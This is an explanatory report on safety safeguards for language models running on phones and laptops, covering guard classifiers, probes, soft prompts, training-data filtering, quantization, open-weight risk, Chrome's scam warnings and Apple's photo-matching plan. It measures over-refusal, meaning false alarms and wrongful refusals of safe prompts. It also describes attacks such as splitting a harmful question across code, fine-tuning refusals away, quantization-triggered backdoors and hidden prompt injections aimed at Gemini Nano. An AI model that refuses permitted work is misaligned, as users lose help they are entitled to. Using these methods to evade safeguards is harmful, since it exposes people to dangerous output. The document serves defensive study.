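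Even a perfect prompt check doesn't examine what the model writes. An attacker can scatter pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and ask the model to put them together. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks could often be detected only after the model had begun to answer.

### Checking the answer in pieces

The app can also release the answer in pieces as the guard approves them. If each piece is 30 tokens, the first text in the example appears after 1 second plus the time for one check.

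Checking the text piece by piece can require a lot of computation if the guard starts again from the beginning each time. It would read 230 tokens to check the first piece, 260 for the next and 500 for the last. That adds up to 3,650 tokens, or 7.3 trillion operations, more than twice as many as the language model needs. The app can avoid this rereading by caching the guard's intermediate values for the text it has already read. The total then falls to about 1.0 trillion operations, but the cache takes extra memory.

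Checking in pieces also means the guard must judge unfinished text. Instructions for making a poison may begin like an ordinary chemistry lesson, and the app can't take back what the user has already read. Smaller pieces shorten the wait but give the guard less text to judge before the app shows each one.

Training such a guard is harder too. Developers usually label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but two exchanges with opposite labels can start with the same harmless paragraph. Ordinary training would push the guard toward a harm score of 50% for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the most weight to the points where the guard was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't stop an answer.

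### Shrinking the guard

Fedorov and colleagues at Meta reduced a 1-billion-parameter guard from 2.8 GB to 440 MB. They removed 4 of its 16 layers, narrowed the others and stored the weights in 4 bits. They also cut the model's output vocabulary from about 128,000 tokens to 20, since a guard only has to write "safe" or "unsafe" and the number of a hazard category. Then they trained the small model to imitate a guard with 8 billion parameters.

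On a Motorola phone, the compressed guard produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens a second. The delay before the first token matters most because the guard gives its verdict at the start of its output, and 2.5 seconds is a long time to wait for a check on every message. The researchers used only the phone's main processor, so an AI chip might be faster. They don't state how long the test text was.

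The next table compares the compressed guard with two larger versions. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the unsafe text a guard catches with how often its flags are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe examples that a guard flagged.

| Guard | Size | English F1 | English false alarms | German false alarms | French false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
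| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Compressed 1-billion-parameter version | 0.4 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% | 13.5% | 7.2% |

In English, compression caused almost no loss, and most of the loss came from using a small guard. Results were worse in other languages. Fedorov and colleagues write that the compressed guard matches or beats the uncompressed one on F1 in five of eight other languages, but by their own figures it does so in only four. Its false-alarm rate was not lower in any of the eight.

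The false-alarm rates come from Meta's internal test set, which may have a larger share of borderline messages than ordinary use. But even at a tenth of the English rate, the check would wrongly flag about one in 120 harmless exchanges, which a frequent user would notice.

Small guards may also lack the knowledge to judge some text. Fedorov and colleagues warn that judging text about defamation, intellectual property and elections can require current facts, and they recommend the 8-billion-parameter guard where developers have the resources to run it. Guards can also have trouble with specialized language. In *ExpGuard*, Choi and colleagues trained a guard for technical fields that outperformed WildGuard, a general guard, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses.

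Small guards may run faster if they assign labels instead of generating text, though this doesn't give them more knowledge. The Llama Guard models write their verdicts one token at a time, which is the slow part of a language model's work. *GLiGuard* presents a newer guard with 0.3 billion parameters that reads the text and assigns several labels without writing anything. At 4 bits, a model of that size would take about 0.15 GB.

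### Reusing the main model's work

The guard and the language model both have to understand the same text, so they can share weights. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) argue that existing guards need too much memory for phones. Their system adapts the language features that the main model has already learned so that they can be used to recognize harmful content. It does this with LoRA, which adds thin matrices to a model's layers instead of training a complete new model. In *Efficient LoRA-Based Guardrail Models for Safe LLM Deployment on Consumer GPUs*, Ahamed, Ravindra and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to home computers.

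Sharing weights saves memory but doesn't necessarily save computation. If the added matrices change the values inside the main model's layers, the device has to run the text through those layers again for the check. In the example, that takes 3.0 trillion operations, three times as many as the separate 1-billion-parameter guard needs.

The guard also depends on the main model, so a developer who replaces that model has to train the guard again. Text that the main model processes incorrectly may cause the guard to make mistakes too.

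A linear probe needs much less computation than a separate guard model. It multiplies values the main model has already computed by learned weights and adds the results to get a harm score for each token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

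On about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 caught almost as many attacks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Sonnet 4 is also a large server model. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test a phone model with 3 billion parameters, which may represent harmful meaning less clearly.

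| Check in the example (illustrative) | Extra memory | Extra operations | Added wait before the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter guard, whole answer held | 0.5 GB | 1.0 trillion | 10 seconds plus the check |
| The same guard, prompt only | 0.5 GB | 0.4 trillion | The check |
| The same guard, pieces of 30 tokens with caching | 0.5 GB plus the cache | 1.0 trillion | 1 second plus the check |
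| 15-million-parameter guard at 16 bits, prompt only | 0.03 GB | 0.006 trillion | About 0.1 seconds |
| LoRA guard on the main model, whole answer held | Little | 3.0 trillion | 10 seconds plus the check |
| Linear probe during generation | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

### Keeping weights in flash storage

Phones have much more flash storage than working memory, so Apple keeps its 20-billion-parameter model in flash. Assuming Apple stores the weights at 4 bits each, the whole model would take 10 GB of flash, but the 1 to 4 billion parameters in use at a time would take only 0.5 to 2 GB of working memory.

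Many large models divide much of their network into "experts" and select only some of them for each token. Apple explains that flash storage is too slow for this, because the phone would have to load new weights for every token. Its model instead selects a set of experts for the whole prompt and repeats the selection only periodically. A large share of the weights always stays in memory, which further reduces loading. Apple also sets the number of active parameters for each task. Dictation, for example, uses 1 billion.

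A 0.5 GB guard needs as much memory as the language model when the model has 1 billion active parameters, and a quarter as much when it has 4 billion. A phone could also keep Apple's language-specific guardrail models in flash and load only the one it needs, but Apple hasn't described how it stores them.

Loading a guard model from flash works better for a single check than for repeated ones. Suppose the phone reads 2 GB a second from flash and has no spare memory. Loading a 0.5 GB guard to check the prompt takes a quarter of a second, and reloading the part of the language model that it displaced takes another quarter. Checking an answer in ten pieces would require ten of these swaps, adding 5 seconds. So an app that checks an answer as it streams needs both models in memory, however much flash the phone has.

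### What a server can afford

A check on a server adds a network round trip. If that takes 100 milliseconds, an illustrative figure, the network delay is similar to LiteLMGuard's delay on a phone. It can be much longer on a poor connection. When the device sends an answer in pieces, the server can check one piece while the device generates the next, so the delays overlap.

A server can run a much larger guard model than a phone can. It can also process text from many users in one batch, reading the guard's weights from memory once for the whole batch, whereas a phone reads them for one person. A phone's guard also takes up memory for someone who may use it five times a day, while a server's guard is in use almost continuously.

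In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a system that checks prompts and answers for content related to weapons of mass destruction. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, assuming efficient methods such as caching. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's chatbot.

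Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compared an updated version of that system with three successors. Paid attackers searched each version for serious holes, meaning methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computation (earlier system = 100) | Queries refused | Serious holes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
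| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Linear probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The system that uses the least computation needs 3.5% of the earlier system's computation, not 3.5% of the language model's. If the 2025 overhead of 23.7% still applied to the earlier system, the new one would add about 0.8% to the computation needed to run the model. This estimate is rough because both the classifiers and the models they guard have changed.

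Most of the saving comes from sending few exchanges to the large classifier. Suppose running that classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute. In the two-classifier version, a model about a third as large screens every exchange and passes on about 10%, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so the total is about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of the compute the two-classifier version uses, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

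The abstract's 0.05% refusal rate can't be compared directly with the 0.38% from 2025, because the two figures come from different traffic and settings. In the newer comparison, the earlier type of system refused only 0.073% of queries, and the system that used the least compute refused slightly more than the version with two classifiers. Some of the refused queries may have been dangerous, so none of these figures is a pure false-alarm rate. The newest system wrongly refused at most 0.05% of all queries.

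That 0.05% also can't be fairly compared with the 8.4% false-alarm rate of Meta's compressed guard, because Anthropic's system looks for a narrow class of dangerous content in ordinary traffic, while Meta tested its guard on a wider range of hazards. The differences in security among Anthropic's three newer systems are uncertain, since they rest on counts of only one, two and five holes, but the evidence for the savings is much stronger.

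### Why the check on the device is often weaker

Anthropic's probe can flag many harmless exchanges because a better classifier reviews what it flags. The probe flagged 5.5% of traffic and the full system refused 0.05%, so the review cleared about 99% of the flagged exchanges. A phone with only the probe would have to refuse every flagged exchange or raise the probe's threshold and miss more harmful ones. The phone could send flagged exchanges to a server for review, but then some of the user's words would leave the device and the review would not work offline.

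A phone could store a larger guard model in flash and load it only for doubtful cases. This seems the most promising way to get a stronger check without a server. Most requests wouldn't need the larger model, and an occasional delay of a few seconds is easier to accept than a delay on every message. But the model has to fit in memory once loaded, and a phone is unlikely to have room for one as capable as the classifier on Anthropic's servers.

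In a long conversation, a guard that reads only the latest message can miss a request spread over several turns, while one that reads the whole conversation has more text to process with each turn. *Defensive M2S* (2026) proposes training guards on compressed conversations. A developer could also limit how much of the conversation the guard reads, which is easier but gives attackers an obvious way around the guard.

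The developer doesn't pay for computation on the user's phone. Pressure to weaken the guard comes instead from users, who notice slow answers, heat and wrongful refusals but rarely notice a harmful answer to someone else that a better guard would have blocked. A developer who supports older phones must also either choose a guard that runs on them or give their owners less protection than people with newer phones.

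These pressures are weaker on a gaming PC, which may have enough spare memory for a large guard, and for narrow jobs such as recognizing spam, where a small classifier may be good enough. They are strongest for a general-purpose language model on an ordinary phone, where the developer is likely to use a small guard with a high threshold and leave the model's answers unchecked. Developers should therefore measure a guard's accuracy on the slowest phone they support, using the compression, threshold and text limits they ship.

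## Can the safeguards be built into the model itself?

A phone with no room for a good guard model could still run a language model that handles harmful requests safely by itself. The phone's owner would then have no separate filter to delete. But the owner would still have the model's weights, so the safeguard would have to keep working after any changes they made to them.

Refusal training is the usual approach, and it takes no extra memory or time on the device. However, anyone who holds a model's weights can train the refusals away with little loss of capability, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues showed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Refusal training is still worth having for the many users who will only type prompts. Researchers have looked for safeguards to add to it that need less memory and time than a guard model, and for safeguards that last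 longer once the weights are released.

### Teaching a model to imitate its guard

Alfarra and colleagues replace a guard model with a soft prompt. A model converts the words of an ordinary system prompt into vectors (lists of numbers) before processing them. A soft prompt consists of vectors from the start, so training can set them to values that don't correspond to any words.

The method begins with a language model and a guard working together. For a prompt x, the language model writes an answer y with probability p(y|x). The guard reads both and estimates the probability that the answer is safe. If it accepts the answer, the user receives y, and otherwise the user receives a fixed refusal. The probability that the user receives a particular response r is therefore:

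p(r|x) = Σ p(y|x) × [p(safe|x,y) × 1(r = y) + p(unsafe|x,y) × 1(r = refusal)]

The sum runs over every answer y the model could write, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model would answer some prompt harmlessly 60% of the time and harmfully 40%. The guard accepts 95% of the harmless answers and 10% of the harmful ones. The user then gets a harmless answer 57% of the time, a harmful one 4%, and a refusal 39%.

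Alfarra and colleagues freeze the language model's weights and place 100 trainable vectors ahead of the user's text. For each of 10,000 training prompts, the original model writes an answer and the guard scores it, so nobody has to label the prompts by hand. Training adjusts the vectors so that the model gives the same answer if the guard scored it as safe, and the refusal if it was scored as unsafe. When the score is uncertain, the guard's probabilities determine how much weight each aim gets.

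The measure of success is the total variation distance between the combined system's responses, p, and those of the model with the soft prompt, q:

D = ½ Σ |p(r|x) − q(r|x)|

If the new model answers the example prompt harmlessly with probability 0.50, answers harmfully with probability 0.10, and refuses with probability 0.40, then D = ½ × (0.07 + 0.06 + 0.01) = 0.07. The researchers prove that for any way of scoring responses from −1 to 1, the two systems' average scores differ by at most 2D, or 0.14 here. If scores run from 0 to 1, as they do when measuring the share of harmful answers, the limit is D. In the example, that share rises by 0.06, within the limit of 0.07.

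Developers can't do much with this guarantee yet. The researchers don't report how small D became, and training uses a substitute for D that is easier to optimize. The bound also compares the new model only with the combined system, so it doesn't help where the guard was wrong. A low average distance doesn't protect against someone who looks for prompts where the distance is large.

The researchers tested the method on four 4-bit models with 1 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2, Gemma 2 and two sizes of Llama 3. They report that the soft prompt improved safety by 20% for Gemma and the larger Llama on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Under a well-known jailbreak, the larger Llama's share of safe responses rose from 37% to 77%.

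These scores depend heavily on the judge. Llama Guard rated 71% of the smaller Llama's original responses to HarmBench as safe. Granite Guardian, a guard from another family, rated 92% of the same responses as safe, and 98% of the responses produced with the soft prompt. Changing the judge therefore made about as much difference as adding the safeguard.

The table shows what the soft prompt cost the larger Llama.

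| Measurement | Original model | With a separate guard | With the soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose instructions it followed (on a phone) | 58.4% | Not reported | 53.5% |
| School math problems solved (on a phone) | 52.2% | Not reported | 49.6% |
| Safe prompts refused | 27.3% | 35.9% | 36.1% |
| Operations per token | 6.2 billion | 8.7 billion | 6.8 billion |

Alfarra and colleagues claim that their method adds less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation. The memory claim is plausible because 100 vectors of about 3,000 16-bit numbers take up 0.6 MB in total, while the model's weights take up about 1.5 GB. The computation claim matches their counts for all four models, but only with 512 tokens of text. The vectors add a fixed amount of computation, which is a larger share of the total when the prompt is short. The phone tests measured usefulness, and the researchers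 report no timings or battery figures.

The refusals of safe prompts deserve more attention than the average safety scores. A variant of the method that used a different measure of distance did about as well on safety but refused 84.6% of safe prompts, so a developer who looked only at the safety score could have shipped it.

Like the guard it replaces, the soft prompt can be removed. It is a small file that the app loads before the user's text, and an owner can restore the original model just by leaving it out. Alfarra and colleagues point out that a single model gives an attacker fewer components to target, but they accept that someone with full access could attack the soft prompt's vectors directly. They also tried the same training with LoRA, whose added matrices a developer can usually merge into the weights, leaving no separate file to delete. The LoRA version was less safe than the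 soft prompt, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. The soft prompt is therefore best suited to phones that don't have enough memory for a guard and whose owners don't want to remove the soft prompt.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it. If the developer removes the dangerous material from the training data, the model may never acquire that knowledge, and an attacker would have to teach it to the model.

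In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. A milder filter used a classifier in the final stage to keep some harmless documents that the strictest filter removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

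The researchers measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. They left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. This precaution was sensible because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the target topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

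Researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training.

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost only around $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. Their expectation seems plausible for specialized laboratory knowledge, but much less so for subjects that ordinary textbooks cover.

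Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Additional training that scrambles the model's processing of harmful text prevented this, but no defense held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text. A phone assistant that can search the web is in a similar position, since a search can put such text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues argue that people with a search tool can find the same text themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for a novice who can find a paper but can't understand it.

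Removing whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When the two methods left models equally ignorant of medicine, filtering tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

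Their largest token-filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. In their experiments, a model didn't need to know a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model learned this poorly and refused many ordinary requests too.

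Filtering training data works best for removing knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as more effective for broad domains than for narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can write an insult or a threat without specialist knowledge. Filtering out a model's ability to write threatening letters would also remove its ability to write firm ones.

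The filter also has to remove most of the material. OpenAI roughly halved the text in several biology datasets when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. They compared gpt-oss with a different model of similar general ability, so they could have missed a small effect, but a model trained on half of a large biology collection can still learn plenty of biology.

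Developers of specialized biology models already rely on data filtering. Evo 2's training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). A small app developer usually can't filter the training data, because someone else trained the model the app uses. The developer can only choose a model whose maker filtered its data well, and makers seldom publish enough detail to judge how well they did so.

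### Training a model to resist alteration

Other researchers try to make dangerous knowledge hard to restore. Most start with a finished model and train it to lose the knowledge, an approach called unlearning, or to withstand later retraining. These defenses have a poor record. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the defenses, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. So O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step result also needs confirmation from people who didn't build the defense.

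In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) intervene earlier, during training. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, the model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

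| Safeguard on a model with about 1 billion parameters | PubMed tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Documents filtered | 0.10 million |
| Documents filtered, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Tokens filtered | 0.23 million |
| Documents filtered, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the attack take about 20 times as long as it did with document filtering alone, with little damage to general ability. For the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the attack took only three times as long. It is encouraging that the advantage grows with model size, but the largest model had a weaker suppression setting, so results across sizes aren't strictly comparable.

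2.09 million tokens is very little text, roughly 15 to 20 novels' worth and about 0.01% of what the model originally trained on.

These figures seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models resisted an attack using 305 million tokens, probably mainly because the tests differed. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of facts, which take longer to learn. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model was no better than the token-filtered one at withholding answers to medical questions, although it had resisted for nine times as long on PubMed. The number of tokens a model can resist therefore means little unless readers also know what the attacker was trying to recover.

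All of these experiments used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, in models far less capable than the best open ones. They suggest that filtering makes an attack harder, but they don't yet show that a capable model would still lack dangerous knowledge after a well-funded attacker tried to add it.

### Compressing a model can weaken its refusals

A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, test it, and then compress it for a phone using quantization, which rounds every weight and can undo part of the training. Suppose refusal training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.54, but the compressed file can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so the change is lost. Many other changes will survive, but if the model was only just inclined to refuse a request, the combined rounding errors may make it answer.

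Nakka and colleagues found that two quantized models, Phi-2 and RedPajama, answered plainly harmful requests on a phone without any jailbreak. The models might have done the same at full precision, so this alone doesn't show that quantization caused the problem. An earlier study they describe provides better evidence. In that study, Llama 2 and Vicuna became less robust to hostile prompts and worse at recognizing immoral actions as they were quantized to fewer bits. Those models are old, so a developer can't assume that a current one will lose as much.

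Attackers can also exploit compression. Nakka and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone quantizes it. A developer who tests only the published version and ships a compressed one would miss the bad behavior.

The remedy is to test the exact file that will run on the device, with the same software and settings, and compare its answers with the full-precision model's. The prompts should include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in each language the app supports. Ordinary ability tests aren't enough, because a model can keep its math score but refuse fewer harmful requests. Alfarra and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice scores are especially sensitive to rounding, so written answers are a better guide to how the model will behave.

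The test set has to be fairly large. If the original model answers 2 of 100 harmful prompts and the compressed one answers 5, the rate is two and a half times as high, but the three extra answers could be due to chance. With 2,000 prompts, the same rates would give 40 and 100 answers, and chance would be unlikely to produce a gap that large.

If the compressed model does worse, the developer can use more bits or repeat the safety training after compression. Alfarra and colleagues' soft prompts have an advantage here because they are trained on models already compressed to 4 bits.

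### Which capabilities should stay off the device?

Since refusals can't be relied on once the weights are released, a developer should judge a model by what it could do if it never refused. Wallace and colleagues did this before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. They took the role of an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

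On one set of biology questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above human experts. Testing only the release version would have missed the model's ability to answer these questions. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, in OpenAI's own tests, and about the same as o3 in tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the altered model stayed below the "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

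OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little danger because another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. If anything, this comparison overstated the danger gpt-oss added, since Wallace and colleagues hadn't retrained the rival models. But the argument becomes risky if every developer uses it. Ten successive releases could each add only a little danger, yet the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" level guards against this gradual increase.

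Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has published hostile fine-tuning tests done before release. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models that can run on a laptop. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* lists compressed versions for computers with 24 or 32 GB and says the safety evaluations covered catastrophic risk. For open weights, such an evaluation is reassuring only if it also covers versions that someone has tried to make dangerous.

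The benefit of holding a capability back depends on how soon someone else will publish it. Casper and colleagues put open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. That range is a rough guide at best, because it comes from 2024 and 2025 sources and the gap in a particular dangerous skill may differ from the gap in general ability. If it still holds, keeping a dangerous capability on a server may delay its appearance in open models by less than a year. That delay could still be valuable if others use it to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the model can find.

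The case for open weights is still strong. They let researchers study a model without its developer's permission, and much safety research would be impossible without them. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models for this reason. Open weights also let people keep their data on their own devices, and stop a few companies from deciding who may use AI and for what. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that American restrictions help foreign labs (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). His argument is persuasive when foreign labs already publish comparable models, but it's a poor reason to be the first to release a dangerous one.

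Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have retrained thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards. Developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The choice should be easy for most models on phones. An assistant that rewrites emails and summarizes articles doesn't need advanced virology, so its developer can filter the subject out and lose very little. A biologist who does need it can use a model on a server.

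Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is harder in cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A coding assistant without it would write less secure code. Its developer should test what an altered version can do with tools and a determined user, and keep the model on a server if it could carry out serious attacks. Until someone shows that filtering or tamper-resistant training works in a model that capable, refusal training doesn't justify putting it on users' devices.

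## What can a server still check or control?

A developer can keep a dangerous capability on a server and have a smaller model do part of the work on the user's device. The developer's control then depends on what the device has to send to the server. The device might send a summary of what the local model found, an encrypted signal that a photo is on a list, the user's whole prompt, or only a request to spend money or use an account.

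### Chrome's scam warnings

Tech support scammers convince people that their computer has a virus, so that they pay for a useless repair or let a stranger control the machine. In May 2025, Google began using Gemini Nano, Chrome's local model, to help recognize web pages used in these scams. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how the browser and Google's servers share the work.

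Chrome runs the model only on pages that show signs typical of these scams, such as the use of a browser function that locks the keyboard. It gives Gemini Nano the page's contents and asks for signals such as the page's intent. An experimental setting in an earlier version of Chrome named two signals, the brand that a page presents and its intent. For example, a page might carry Microsoft's name and display a message urging visitors to call a number.

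Chrome sends the signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. Safe Browsing combines them with other information about the site and returns the final verdict. If the page is probably a scam, Chrome shows a warning before the page. This applies only to users who have turned on Enhanced Protection, an optional mode of Safe Browsing. Other users benefit later, when Google adds newly found scam sites to its blocklists.

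Google reads the page on the device because its crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically) can miss malicious sites. The average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, and some sites show crawlers a harmless page. The local model reads the page that the user sees. The server adds information that a single browser lacks, and scammers can't copy its decision rules onto their own computers.

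Google has not published a measurement of how many scams Gemini Nano catches that Safe Browsing would otherwise have missed. Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* claims that Enhanced Protection keeps users twice as safe as the standard mode, but that figure covers the whole mode, not just this check. The Decoder's *Google deploys AI in Chrome to detect and block online scams* reports a drop of more than 80% in fake airline support pages, but that figure is for Google Search.

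The user wants the warning and has no reason to send Google a false report, but the scammer does. The scammer can try to cause one through the page itself, for example with hidden text telling Gemini Nano to describe the page as a shoe shop, or can delay the fake virus alert until the model has processed the page. Bawa and colleagues say they are still working on both prompt injection and this kind of timing trick. Someone could also alter a few thousand copies of Chromium to report a competitor's shop as a scam, so Google shouldn't block a site based on such reports alone.

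Losing the connection matters little here, because the user usually can't open a new scam page offline. If the page loads but Safe Browsing is unreachable, Chrome has to rely on Gemini Nano's output alone or show no new warning.

### Apple's 2021 plan to match photos

Safe Browsing receives a description of every page that the local model examines. In August 2021, Apple announced a system that would have revealed much less. It was meant to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people upload to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. Apple would have learned nothing about photos that didn't match a list of these images, and it could have viewed evidence about matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches.

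Apple's *CSAM Detection* technical summary (2021) describes a system for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The phone would first compute a fingerprint of each photo with a neural network called NeuralHash. An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely when one pixel changes, but NeuralHash should give a resized or recompressed copy the same fingerprint as the original.

Child-safety organizations would supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple would scramble, or "blind", each fingerprint with a secret key that only its server held, then put the blinded list on every phone. A phone's owner could not read the list or use it to test whether a particular photo was on it.

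For each upload, the phone would attach a "safety voucher" containing the photo's fingerprint and a low-resolution copy, both under two layers of encryption. The phone would derive the outer layer's key from the fingerprint and the blinded database, so that Apple's server could open that layer only if the photo matched. The phone itself couldn't detect a match.

The inner layer used secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that nobody can reconstruct it without enough of them. Suppose the key is 7 and the threshold is two matches. The phone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line:

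y = 7 + 3x

Each matching voucher reveals one point on the line, such as (1, 10) or (2, 13). The key is the line's value at x = 0. One point doesn't reveal the key, because lines with every possible value at x = 0 pass through it, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone would use a curve that takes 30 points to determine. Phones would also send some dummy matches so that, below the threshold, Apple couldn't tell how many real matches an account had.

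Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's staff would look at the low-resolution copies. If they confirmed the matches, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.

The threshold protects well against accidental matches. According to Apple's *Security Threat Model Review* (2021), NeuralHash produced 3 false matches in a test with 100 million ordinary images. Apple assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, when it set the threshold at 30. At that rate, someone with a million photos should expect one false match, and the chance of 30 or more is about 10⁻³³ if the errors are independent. Errors in a real photo library may not be independent, since a parent may take 40 nearly identical pictures of a child in a bath, but the margin is very large.

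### Why Apple dropped the plan

Many of the objections were about what else the system could do. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), a paper by 14 security researchers, argued that the same technique would work for any list of images. A government could demand that Apple add pictures popular with dissidents, and the phone's owner couldn't see the addition because Apple had blinded the list. Apple planned to check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but the technique didn't require that limit.

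Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University, who had built a similar system themselves, warned publicly that it could serve surveillance and censorship.

Apple replied that it would refuse such demands. It also said every user worldwide would get the same database, each entry would have to come from organizations under at least two governments, and people could compare the fingerprint of the database on their phone with a published one. These measures would make it hard to target one person secretly. They wouldn't help much if several governments openly required Apple to search for something else, since Apple's refusal was only a promise.

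Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's operating systems, and others soon made pairs of unrelated images with identical fingerprints. An attacker with fingerprints from the list could have made harmless-looking pictures that matched them and tried to get a victim to save 30 of them. Apple replied that the extracted version wasn't final, and that its server would check suspected matches with a second, secret fingerprint before any employee looked at them. This was a reasonable defense against false accusations, but it didn't stop offenders from altering images on their own computers until NeuralHash no longer recognized them.

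Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In August 2023, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision to a campaign group in a letter that WIRED published. His reasons were similar to the critics'. He wrote that scanning everyone's private storage would give data thieves new openings and could lead to wider surveillance.

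An offender could have avoided the system by turning off iCloud Photos. A modified phone could also have attached a voucher made from a harmless photo to an illegal one. Apple could require a voucher with every upload, but it couldn't tell whether the voucher belonged to the photo without examining the photo. Keeping the phone offline would only have postponed the check until the next upload.

Image matching is also little help with most of what a local AI model produces. A newly generated image isn't on a list of known images, and a model can phrase the same harmful answer in thousands of ways.

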